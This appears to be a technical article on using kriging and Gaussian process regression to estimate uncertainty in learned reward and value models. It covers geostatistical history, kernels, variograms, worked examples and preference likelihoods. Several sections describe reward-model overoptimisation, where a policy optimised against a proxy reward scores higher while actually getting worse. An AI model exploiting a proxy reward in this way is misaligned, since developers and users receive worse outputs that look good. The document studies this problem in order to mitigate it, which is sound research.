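# Kriging and Gaussian process regression as a measure of uncertainty in learned reward and value models

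## Kriging, Gaussian processes and learned rewards: the background

Kriging is a statistical method for predicting a quantity at unmeasured places from measurements at other places. It relies on an assumption about how strongly values at different places correlate, and it gives each prediction a variance, which is small near the measurements and large far from them. The method originated in gold mining. Machine-learning researchers call essentially the same method Gaussian process regression, and in their work the "places" can be any inputs whose similarity can be quantified, including a language model's responses.

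Developers train language models to score well on a reward model, whose scores are reliable only for responses close to the judgements it was trained on. Optimising hard for the score can therefore produce bad responses that score well. An estimate of the score's variance might give warning before that happens.

### From gold grades to Gaussian processes

Around 1950, the South African mining engineer Danie Krige studied how mines select which panels of ore to dig. Digging out a panel pays only if its grade, the gold content per tonne, exceeds some cutoff. Engineers couldn't know the true grade in advance, so they estimated it by averaging the samples in and around the panel. Krige went through the records of several orebodies and found that panels chosen at high cutoffs were on average poorer than estimated. Selecting the highest estimates favours panels whose samples happened to be richer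 than the panel itself, as well as panels with rich ore. Krige corrected for this by pulling each estimate towards the average of the whole orebody. He gave a weight λ to the panel's own samples and 1 − λ to the general average, and found λ by regression.

In the early 1960s the French mathematician Georges Matheron generalised this. He gave each sample its own weight, required the weights to sum to one, and chose them to minimise the variance of the estimation error. He called the method kriging. According to an obituary in Engineering News, *SA’s giant of geostatistics is no more*, Krige introduced it in the same years at two large Anglovaal gold mines, and this was the first routine kriging of ore reserves anywhere. The Soviet meteorologist Lev Gandin independently reached nearly the same method. In *The origins of kriging*, Cressie (1990) equates kriging with optimal linear prediction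 in space and judges earlier techniques by how close they came to that.

In the 1980s, statisticians began to use kriging beyond maps, applying it to the output of slow computer simulations. A "location" was now a setting of design variables. Marinescu (2024), in *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression*, traces kriging and Gaussian process regression to separate origins and writes that the latter became popular in machine learning in the 1990s. Suryasentana and Sheil (2023), in *Demystifying the connections between Gaussian Process regression and kriging theories*, point out that Gaussian process regression has a long history in geostatistics under the older name, kriging.

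### The vocabulary, on one ore field

Suppose a geologist drills forty boreholes across a field two kilometres wide and measures the gold grade in each. The unknown function gives the grade at every point in the field. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define it as one where the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a covariance function completely determine that distribution.

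The covariance function, or kernel, gives the assumed covariance between the values at two inputs x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The prior variance s² is the variance of the grade at any one point before drilling. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move before the grade can change much. Suppose the standard deviation s is 2 grams per tonne, so s² is 4, and ℓ is 200 metres.

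The geologist does not know these numbers at the start and reads them off a variogram. For every pair of boreholes she takes half the squared difference between the two grades, and she averages these over pairs that lie about equally far apart. (Some authors call the halved version a semivariogram.) Neighbouring holes differ little and distant ones a lot, so the curve climbs with distance and then levels off at a plateau called the sill. It does not start from zero either. Two cores taken side by side already disagree, because assays are imprecise and because gold comes in grains. Geostatisticians call this jump at zero distance the nugget. If it is 0.5 and consists of measurement noise alone, the field looks like this:

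| Distance between boreholes | Correlation of the true grades | Covariance | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.88 | 3.53 | 0.97 |
| 200 m | 0.61 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| 400 m | 0.14 | 0.54 | 3.96 |
| 800 m | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.50 |

The plateau stands at 4.5, and taking off the noise gives back the prior variance of 4.

Pooling pairs from across the field is valid only under stationarity, the assumption that covariance depends on the separation between two points and not on their location. The geologist needs this assumption because she has only one orebody from which to estimate the covariance. A fault with smooth ore on one side and patchy ore on the other would violate it, and a single variogram would describe neither side accurately.

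With the kernel fixed, kriging gives a predicted grade and a predictive variance at every point. The variance is small beside a borehole. Six hundred metres from the nearest borehole, or three length scales away, it is almost back to 4, and the prediction is little more than the field average. Predictions that far from the data are extrapolations, and the variance reflects this if the kernel is right.

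### Learned rewards and their optimisers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first collect judgements from annotators, who see a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and cautions that officeholders change. The annotator prefers the second answer.

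To turn such choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. A reward model is a network fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Since only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the zero point. The geologist measures the grade itself, with some error, while an annotator supplies only the noisy sign of a difference in reward.

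The network is usually a pretrained language model followed by a linear layer. The language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a long vector of internal features φ(x, y), and the linear layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Liu and colleagues list embedding sizes from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. These vectors are the obvious choice for a response's coordinates, but it is much harder to tell whether distance between them is meaningful than it was for Krige, who measured distance on an ore field.

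When a system acts over many steps, the quantity to learn is often the value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards from a given state under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum. A policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, that selects the next action. The training data are returns, the total rewards from actual runs. Many methods for language models simplify this to a single step with one prompt, one response and one reward, though the widely used algorithm PPO still trains a value function to stabilize its updates.

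Developers then put the learned reward to work. The simplest way is best-of-N: sample N responses and return the one with the highest score. The other common way, reinforcement learning, changes the policy itself, normally with a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ sets the size of the charge. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, averages over the new policy's responses the logarithm of how much more probable they have become than under the reference. It also serves as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-N it comes to at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand.

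### Overoptimisation, and how to measure it

Optimising too hard against a learned reward makes responses worse while their score improves. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, since each level of optimisation needs many new labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a method that most later work has copied. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the team trained smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. This let them calculate the proxy's error, which nobody can observe when the judges are people, by subtracting the gold score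 from the proxy score.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial gain and β is the rate at which it decays. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The team chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, so its fit there was a prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance.

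In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also distinguish two ways a proxy can mislead. In the first, the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold score is the proxy score pulled towards the mean by the factor Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), at least when both are Gaussian. This factor is Krige's λ in other notation, and the same effect made the panels disappointing. It cannot explain why the gold score falls, because with noise of the same size everywhere, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score, and the gold curve should flatten without turning down. Gao and colleagues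 attribute most of the decline to the second mechanism, in which optimisation moves the responses out of the training distribution and the link between the two scores weakens. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

A variance can change which response best-of-N selects only if it differs between responses. If it is equal for all of them, it shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

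Later studies found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimisation in methods that train no separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the proxy-and-gold design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gold score grew as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact exponent is less certain than the slow growth. The paper's theory, which treats responses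 as independent draws from a Gaussian, implies that the tolerable divergence grows like log M. Ten times as many comparisons would then allow about 2.3 more units of KL, or roughly a tenfold larger N.

Labelling more data is therefore a slow remedy. A limit on KL is blunt because KL contains no information about where the comparisons lie, so the limit treats a move into a well-sampled region the same as an equally large move into an unlabelled one. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move far in directions that don't affect the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour.

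### Ignorance and noise

A preference can be hard to predict because the judgements are noisy or because there is too little data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, noise means that annotators who compare two equally good responses will prefer each one half the time. More labels give a better estimate of that probability, but the next label is still equally likely to go either way. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could remove. If nobody has compared responses of a certain sort, for example, their reward might be high or low. On the ore field, noise is the disagreement between two assays of the same core, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ground that nobody has drilled.

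A reward model's predicted probability does not distinguish label noise from a lack of relevant training data. An output of 50% can mean that the responses are equally good or that the training data have no bearing on them. Best-of-N can safely pick either response in the first case, but risks picking the worse one in the second. Label noise can be large without doing much harm. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of the 300,000 differed from the noise-free ones, yet the best gold score grew along much the same curve. Overoptimisation can also occur without label noise, as it did in the original proxy-and-gold experiments.

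Some errors fit neither category. They come from a model's assumptions, so a variance computed under those assumptions does not account for them. For example, annotators differ in expertise and values, so a model with one reward for everyone will be wrong about some of them however much data it has. Labels can also fail to reflect what people want. The proxy-and-gold design excludes this problem because it treats the gold model as the truth.

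### What a useful variance would have to do

Can the predictive variance from kriging or a similar method show where an optimiser should not rely on a learned reward? If so, a developer could subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the score, or send responses with high variance to human judges.

To be a useful measure of uncertainty in a learned reward, the variance has to be large where the errors are large. Kriging doesn't guarantee this. Its variance depends on how far a response is from the training data, as measured by the kernel, and a proxy reward can be badly wrong about a response that looks close to familiar ones. Overestimates matter most, because a search for high scores selects them.

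The match also has to hold in the region the optimiser reaches. Developers normally test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Optimisation shifts that distribution, and Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on the original distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the new one. Variances can also be well calibrated on ordinary responses but far too small on the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses.

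Exact kriging also takes a lot of computation and memory, because it requires solving a linear system with one row per measurement. With 300,000 comparisons, the matrix alone would fill about 720 gigabytes at double precision. Best-of-N also needs a variance for every candidate, because the variances may change which one wins.

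## Computing a prediction and its variance from noisy measurements

Exact kriging involves solving a large linear system because Matheron required the weights to minimise the variance of the estimation error. In this section, the measurements are numbers, such as gold assays or ratings on a ten-point scale; comparisons between responses need further steps. We write x for a whole input (for a language model, the prompt together with the response), f(x) for the true value there, and y for a noisy measurement of f(x).

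### The best linear unbiased predictor

Suppose there are n measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ. The errors εᵢ have mean zero and variance σ², and they are independent of each other and of f. Suppose also that f has the same known mean m everywhere, the case geostatisticians call simple kriging. The prediction at a new input x* is the mean plus a weighted sum of the measured departures from it:

f̂(x*) = m + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − m)

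Any weights make this unbiased, because each departure is zero on average. That leaves the weights free to minimise the variance of the error f̂(x*) − f(x*). Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between the measured inputs, k* the vector of kernel values k(xᵢ, x*) between the measured inputs and the new one, and I the identity matrix. The rule for the variance of a sum gives

error variance = λᵀ(K + σ²I)λ − 2λᵀk* + k(x*, x*)

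The first term is the variance of the weighted sum itself. Noise adds σ² to the diagonal of K and nothing elsewhere, since each error correlates only with itself. The last term is the prior variance at x*. Setting the derivative with respect to every weight to zero gives n equations for the n weights,

(K + σ²I)λ = k*

and substituting the solution back gives the kriging variance:

V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

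The prediction's variance is the prior variance minus the part that the measurements explain. The derivation uses only means and covariances, so it doesn't require a Gaussian distribution.

The matrix K also reduces the weight of redundant measurements. *Kriging* (Bohling, 2005) predicts the porosity of rock, the share of its volume that is pore space, from six nearby wells. Two of the wells have almost the same covariance with the target, 0.38 and 0.37, but their weights are 0.15 and −0.03. The second well is 447 metres from another well that is closer to the target, so it adds almost no information. An average weighted by distance alone would not account for this redundancy. Likewise, a thousand near-identical responses in a training set average out the noise in their ratings but provide little information about responses unlike them.

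### Conditioning a joint Gaussian

Machine-learning texts usually reach the same formulas from a stronger assumption. If f is a Gaussian process and the noise is Gaussian too, then the measurements and the unknown value f(x*) have a joint Gaussian distribution. *Regression* sets the mean to zero for simplicity, so that the covariance matrix holds everything:

| | y | f(x*) |
|---|---|---|
| y | K + σ²I | k* |
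| f(x*) | k*ᵀ | k(x*, x*) |

To find the distribution of f(x*) given y, we can write f(x*) = λᵀy + e, where λ are the kriging weights, λᵀy is the prediction and e is the remainder. The covariance between e and the measurements is k* − (K + σ²I)λ, which is zero because the weights solve (K + σ²I)λ = k*. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so learning y doesn't change the distribution of e. Given y, f(x*) therefore has mean λᵀy and the same variance as e, which is V(x*), so the two derivations agree.

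Kriging is the best linear unbiased predictor, and V is its mean squared error, even without the Gaussian assumption. Under that assumption, no predictor of any kind has a smaller expected squared error, and the prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a 95% interval.

The best prediction depends on the variance when overestimates do more harm than underestimates, as they do when an optimiser searches for high scores. The National Research Council's *Geostatistical Analysis of Spatial Data* (1991) includes a loss function for such cases, which grows exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly in the other. If the loss grows exponentially for overestimates, the prediction that minimises it is the mean minus aV/2, where V is the variance and a sets how steeply the loss rises.

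The variance takes far more computation than the mean. After one factorisation of the matrix, which takes about n³/6 operations, each new mean takes about n multiplications and each new variance about n²/2. With 300,000 measurements, that is 45 billion operations for the variance of one candidate response. Geostatisticians often keep only the nearest measurements. For example, Bohling's maps use sixteen wells for each grid point.

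### Two measurements, worked through

This example uses a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale 1, a prior mean of 0 and noise variance 0.1. The measurements are 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 1. The covariance between the two true values is exp(−0.5) = 0.6065, so K + σ²I has diagonal entries of 1.1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.6065.

At x = 0.5, halfway between them, both covariances with the target are exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. By symmetry the two weights are equal, and each equation reduces to 1.7065λ = 0.8825, so λ = 0.5171. The prediction and its variance are

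mean = 0.5171 × 1.0 + 0.5171 × 0.4 = 0.72

variance = 1 − 2 × 0.8825 × 0.5171 = 0.09

At x = 3 the covariances with the target are exp(−4.5) = 0.0111 and exp(−2) = 0.1353. The equations are

1.1λ₁ + 0.6065λ₂ = 0.0111

0.6065λ₁ + 1.1λ₂ = 0.1353

and their solution is λ₁ = −0.083 and λ₂ = 0.169. This gives

mean = −0.083 × 1.0 + 0.169 × 0.4 = −0.02

variance = 1 − (0.0111 × (−0.083) + 0.1353 × 0.169) = 0.98

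The prediction is slightly negative although both measurements are positive. The function fell between 0 and 1, and because the kernel assumes a smooth function, the fall continues a little way. The 95% interval for f runs from 0.14 to 1.30 at x = 0.5 and from −1.95 to 1.92 at x = 3. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

| x | Prediction | Variance of f(x) | Variance of a new measurement |
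|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Even at x = 0 the prediction is 0.90 and not the measured 1.0, since part of that measurement is probably noise.

### Far from the data, and regardless of the values

As x* moves away from the measurements, every entry of k* shrinks towards zero, and so do the weights. The prediction returns to the prior mean and its variance to the prior variance. In the example, both are close to their prior values two length scales past the last measurement.

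The choice of prior mean therefore matters for a learned reward. If a developer sets it to the average reward of ordinary responses, a response unlike anything in the data gets an average score, and best-of-N will reject it whenever a familiar candidate scores higher. A prior mean set too high would favour the unfamiliar response. The variance also stops rising once it reaches the prior variance, so it is the same for responses ten and a thousand length scales from the data. A developer can use it to identify both as extrapolations, but not to tell which is farther from the data.

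The measured values y do not appear in the formula for V, so they affect the variance only through the choice of kernel. For a given kernel, the variance depends on where the measurements lie and how noisy they are. If the second measurement had been −5 instead of 0.4, the variance at x = 0.5 would still be 0.09, even though a drop of 6 between the two points is a six-standard-deviation event under this kernel. A kriging variance can therefore be a poor guide to local accuracy where the function is rougher than the kernel implies.

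This property is useful for planning, because an analyst can calculate how much a measurement would reduce the variance before taking it. With the kernel and noise held fixed, an extra measurement never increases the variance anywhere. The National Research Council chapter describes a network of 19 stations that monitored acid rain in the eastern United States, with eleven candidate sites for a twentieth. For each candidate, the analysts calculated the average kriging variance at the other ten if a station were added there. Baltimore gave the lowest average, 2.56, followed by Minneapolis at 2.59, and Charlottesville gave the highest, 2.77. Researchers could use the same calculation to choose which responses to send to human raters.

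### When the mean or the trend is unknown

Simple kriging assumes a known mean, and in practice there seldom is one. Ordinary kriging treats the mean as an unknown constant. The predictor becomes Σ λᵢyᵢ, and it is unbiased for every possible mean only if the weights sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint, which adds one row and one column to the linear system. The resulting variance is the simple kriging variance plus a second term:

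V_ordinary = V + (1 − 1ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*)² / (1ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹1)

Here **1** is a vector of ones, and the fraction 1 / (**1**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**1**) is the variance of the estimated mean. The squared factor measures how much the prediction relies on that mean, and it equals one minus the sum of the simple kriging weights. At points surrounded by measurements, those weights sum to nearly one, so estimating the mean adds very little variance. In Bohling's porosity example, it raises the standard deviation from 0.488 to 0.490 percentage points. Far from the measurements, the weights approach zero and the full variance of the estimated mean is added.

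Universal kriging goes a step further and replaces the constant with a trend, such as a straight line or a plane, whose coefficients are also unknown. Each coefficient adds a constraint on the weights and a further contribution to the variance. *Regression* derives the same results by giving the coefficients a Gaussian prior and letting its variance go to infinity. The three versions give very different answers for the two measurements above:

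| Assumption about the mean | Prediction and variance at x = 0.5 | At x = 3 | At x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, equal to 0 | 0.72 and 0.09 | −0.02 and 0.98 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| Unknown constant | 0.70 and 0.09 | 0.62 and 1.69 | 0.70 and 1.85 |
| Unknown straight line | 0.70 and 0.09 | −0.80 and 7.25 | −5.00 and 90.9 |

The choice of mean hardly matters between the measurements. Outside their range, the prediction and variance strictly return to the prior only in the first row. With an unknown constant, the prediction returns to the estimated mean, and the variance levels off above the prior variance. With a straight line, the prediction never levels off, and the variance grows roughly as the square of the distance.

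The last row resembles a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers. If the two measurements had been 0.4 and then 1.0, the straight line would predict 6.4 at x = 10, well above anything measured. The standard deviation there is 9.5, so the variance shows that the prediction is unreliable, but an optimiser that uses only the prediction would still choose that point.

Analysts often cannot tell from the data how much of a pattern belongs to the trend and how much to the kernel. As the National Research Council chapter puts it, "What is one person's mean structure could be another person's correlation structure." Analysts usually decide on scientific grounds or by habit, and Bohling notes that they rarely use a trend more complicated than first-order.

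### Noise, fine-scale variation and the right variance

Measurements often differ in noise variance. One response may have a single rating and another the average of ten, which has a tenth of the variance. Datamine's *Kriging with Measurement Error*, a guide to a kriging program for mining, explains that the only change to the system is to replace the common σ² on the diagonal with each measurement's own noise variance. The right-hand side k* stays the same. If the noise variance at x = 1 in the example rises from 0.1 to 1, the weights at x = 0.5 change from 0.52 each to 0.24 for that measurement and 0.67 for the other. The prediction moves to 0.77, closer to the more reliable measurement, and the variance roughly doubles to 0.20.

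Weighting measurements by their noise can bias predictions if the noise depends on the value being measured. In *Filtered Kriging for Spatial Data with Heterogeneous Measurement Error Variances*, Christensen (2011) points out that high readings in air-pollution data tend to be noisier. Kriging then gives them less weight, so its predictions are too low where pollution is worst. Christensen addresses this by first transforming the data so that the noise variance no longer rises with the reading.

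The nugget in a variogram can overstate the noise because it also includes real variation at distances too short for the data to resolve, such as the variation caused by gold grains in an ore field. Similarly, two of a language model's solutions to a maths problem might differ in one digit and have almost the same embedding, though one is right and the other wrong. More ratings would reduce the noise but not the difference between the solutions' true rewards.

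The variance depends on how the nugget is split between measurement noise and fine-scale variation. If the 0.1 in the worked example is fine-scale variation and the measurements are exact, the prediction at x = 0.5 is still 0.72, but the variance of the true value there is 0.19 instead of 0.09, because the true value now includes the fine-scale variation. At x = 0, the prediction equals the measured 1.0 and has zero variance. Christensen and Datamine both describe how the prediction at unmeasured points stays the same while the variance changes. Christensen adds that treating the whole nugget as noise makes the map too smooth.

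Separating the two parts requires repeated measurements at the same location, which differ only through noise. Esri's *Understanding measurement error*, a help page for the mapping software ArcGIS, gives the example of dividing one soil sample among several laboratories. Without repeats, the user has to assume a split. By default, earlier versions of ArcGIS counted none of the nugget as noise, and version 10 counts all of it. To estimate the split for a reward model, a developer would have several people rate the same response, then compare their disagreement with the differences between ratings of near-identical responses.

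The last column of the first results table shows the variance of a new measurement, which is V plus the noise variance. This is the right variance for checking predictions against held-out ratings, since those ratings contain noise too. The variance of f alone is better for flagging extrapolation. Noise doesn't depend on how far an input is from the data, so including it reduces the relative difference between near and far inputs. Between x = 0.5 and x = 3, the variance of f rises elevenfold, while the variance of a new measurement rises less than sixfold.

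When noise differs between inputs, ranking them by the variance of a new rating instead of the variance of the true reward can reverse their order. Suppose raters disagree strongly about jokes, with a noise variance of 4, and a thousand of them have rated the same joke. With a prior variance of 1, the variance of the joke's true reward is 1/(1 + 1000/4) = 0.004, while the variance of a new rating is 4.004. For a response of an entirely unfamiliar kind, with a noise variance of 0.1, the two variances are 1 and 1.1. Flagging uncertain responses by the variance of a new rating would select the joke, even though its average rating is known almost exactly, and miss the unfamiliar response.

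### Fitting the kernel

All these formulas take the kernel as given, but the analyst usually has to estimate it from the same measurements. The geostatistical way is to compute the variogram and fit a curve to it. The curve must come from a permitted family, because an arbitrary line through the points could imply a negative variance for some weighted sum of values. A common method chooses the parameters that minimise

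Σ N(h) · [γ̂(h)/γ(h) − 1]²

where γ̂(h) is the measured variogram at distance h, γ(h) is the fitted curve and N(h) is the number of pairs at that distance. Distances with many pairs count for more. Errors are relative to the curve, so the fit has to be close at short distances, where the curve is low. According to the National Research Council chapter, this method usually did well and never did poorly in simulations against maximum likelihood and other competitors. The nugget remains hard to estimate, since it requires extending the curve to zero distance. SAS's *The KRIGE2D Procedure*, the manual for a statistics package, therefore stresses the importance of having some measurements close together.

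Machine-learning practitioners usually choose the kernel parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a zero prior mean, the logarithm of that probability density is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the data look typical under the kernel. The second, which contains the determinant of the matrix, penalises a kernel flexible enough to fit almost any data. *Regression* illustrates the trade-off with data simulated at a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the length scale fixed at 0.3, the best fit is a function that wiggles through the points, with almost no noise. With it fixed at 3, the best fit is a slowly varying function with a noise standard deviation of 0.89. The likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative.

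With little data, the likelihood can be nearly flat. The two measurements in the worked example are only about 1.5 times as probable under a length scale of 3 as under one of 0.3, yet the variance at x = 0.5 is 0.05 with the longer scale and 0.89 with the shorter. At x = 3, the variances are 0.39 and 1.00. Standard practice is to insert the best-fitting parameter values into the formula for V as if they were known. The full variance is the average of V over all plausible kernels plus the variance of the prediction across those kernels. Using a single kernel replaces the average with one value and omits the variance across kernels.

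The National Research Council chapter listed the effect of estimated variogram parameters as an open problem in 1991. Muré (2018), in *A Comprehensive Bayesian Treatment of the Universal Kriging model with Matérn*, measured this effect by simulation. He drew functions of three variables from a Gaussian process, measured each at 30 random points, and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true value at other points. They contained it 95% of the time when the kernel was known, but only 88–90% of the time when the length scales were fitted by maximum likelihood. Averaging over the plausible length scales brought coverage back to 94–95% but widened the intervals. In one setting, their mean width was 2.58, compared with 2.06 with maximum likelihood and 2.23 with the true kernel.

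All the fitted methods in Muré's comparison allowed for uncertainty in the mean and the prior variance, so the shortfall in coverage came from plugging in estimates of just three length scales. The simulations also used the correct family of kernels. When a linear trend also had to be estimated, coverage was 87–89% with maximum likelihood and 92–94% with averaging over length scales.

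## Fitting a Gaussian process to preference comparisons and to returns

The kriging formulas need measurements that equal the unknown function plus noise. Annotators who compare two responses report only which is better, and an agent that collects rewards step by step never observes the value of a state. Both kinds of data still depend on differences between unknown values, so a Gaussian process can learn from them with a different likelihood (the probability of the data given the function). The exact formulas still apply to step-by-step rewards as long as the data come from the policy whose values the analyst wants, but comparisons require an approximation.

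### A likelihood for comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model applies a logistic function to the reward difference d = f(a) − f(b) between responses a and b. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a close relative, the probit. They supposed that the annotator perceives each reward with an independent Gaussian error of variance σ² and picks whichever seems higher. The difference between two such errors has variance 2σ², so

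P(a preferred to b) = Φ(d / √(2σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. After rescaling, the logistic and probit curves nearly coincide. They differ in how they treat surprising answers. If the model is confident that b is better and the annotator picks a, the penalty −ln P grows in proportion to the size of the contradicted difference under the logistic, and roughly in proportion to its square under the probit. A single mislabelled comparison therefore pulls harder on a probit model.

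Doubling every reward and σ together leaves all the probit probabilities unchanged, so comparisons do not determine the units of reward either. Chu and Ghahramani's kernel has a prior variance of 1, which sets the units, and they estimate σ from the data. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the noise instead, which leaves the prior variance as the free parameter.

### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

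Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor for each measurement. When the measurements are numbers with Gaussian noise, each factor is a bell curve in f, so a Gaussian prior gives a Gaussian posterior. When the measurement is a comparison in which a was preferred to b, the factor is an S-shaped curve in f(a) − f(b) that levels off at 0 and 1. It nearly eliminates functions that make b much better than a but barely changes the weight of those that make a much better, so the posterior is skewed and no longer Gaussian.

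Chu and Ghahramani replace this lopsided distribution with a Gaussian that matches it at its peak. This is the Laplace approximation. Let **f** be the vector of rewards of the n distinct responses in the data and K their kernel matrix. The peak is the vector **f̂** that minimises

S(**f**) = −Σ ln P(observed answer | **f**) + ½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**

The sum runs over all comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a standard optimiser such as Newton's method can find the peak without getting stuck in a false one. The next step is to measure how sharply the first term curves there. Each comparison adds a weight w to the diagonal entries of its two responses in a matrix W, and −w to the two entries that link them. Under the Bradley–Terry model w = p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability of the answer. The approximate posterior covariance of **f** is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, and for a new response

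mean = k*ᵀK⁻¹**f̂**

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(I + WK)⁻¹Wk*

If W were invertible, the matrix in the middle would equal (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹, which is the kriging formula with W⁻¹ in place of the noise σ²I. But W is singular, as the next subsection explains, so practitioners use the form above or add a tiny number to the diagonal of W.

In effect, each comparison becomes a numerical measurement of the difference d with noise variance 1/w. This variance is large, at 4 for two responses that the model rates equal, 9.5 when their rewards differ by 2, and 57 when they differ by 4. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) includes the same factor p(1 − p) in a formula for how informative a comparison is for learning a language model's reward function. It likens pairs with very different rewards to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either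 player. Unlike in ordinary kriging, the answers affect the variance, because they change the fitted probabilities and therefore the weights.

Suppose two responses have independent priors with unit variance, and a single comparison under the Bradley–Terry model favors A over B. By symmetry, f(A) = −f(B) at the posterior peak, and S is smallest at f(A) = 0.34. The fitted probability that A is better is 0.66, so w is 0.22. The comparison raises the precision of the difference f(A) − f(B) from 0.5 to 0.72, which lowers its variance from 2 to 1.38. Integrating the true posterior numerically gives a variance of 1.47, so the Laplace approximation underestimates it by about 6%.

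| | Prior | One comparison, Laplace | One comparison, exact | Unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of f(A) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Covariance of f(A) and f(B) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Variance of f(A) − f(B) | 2 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 0 |

Chu and Ghahramani chose the kernel parameters that maximise the probability of all the answers, which they computed with the same approximation. They tested the method on five regression datasets converted into comparisons, with 100 to 1,000 pairs for training and 20,000 for testing. It made significantly fewer errors than a support vector machine on three of the five. On a dataset about computer hardware, for example, its error rate was 12.1%, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine. They tested only the accuracy of the predicted answers, not of the variances.

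The method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct responses and barely depends on the number of comparisons. This worked well in the document-ranking experiment, which drew up to 1,000 pairs from 201 documents. The method is poorly suited to language-model data, because there are twice as many responses as comparisons if each response appears in only one comparison.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

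The last column of the table shows that the variance of f(A) does not fall below 0.50, even after unlimited comparisons. The likelihood depends only on f(A) − f(B), so the sum f(A) + f(B) keeps its prior variance of 2. A quarter of that variance, 0.50, remains in each reward.

The same holds for any number of responses. In the proof that S is convex, Chu and Ghahramani show that for any vector **y** the quantity **y**ᵀW**y** is a sum of terms w(yᵢ − yⱼ)², one for each comparison. If all entries of **y** are equal, every term is zero. The likelihood is therefore flat in the direction that adds a constant to all rewards, so W has no inverse.

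Only the prior limits the constant. Once comparisons have settled every difference, the remaining variance of the common level is

1 / (**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**)

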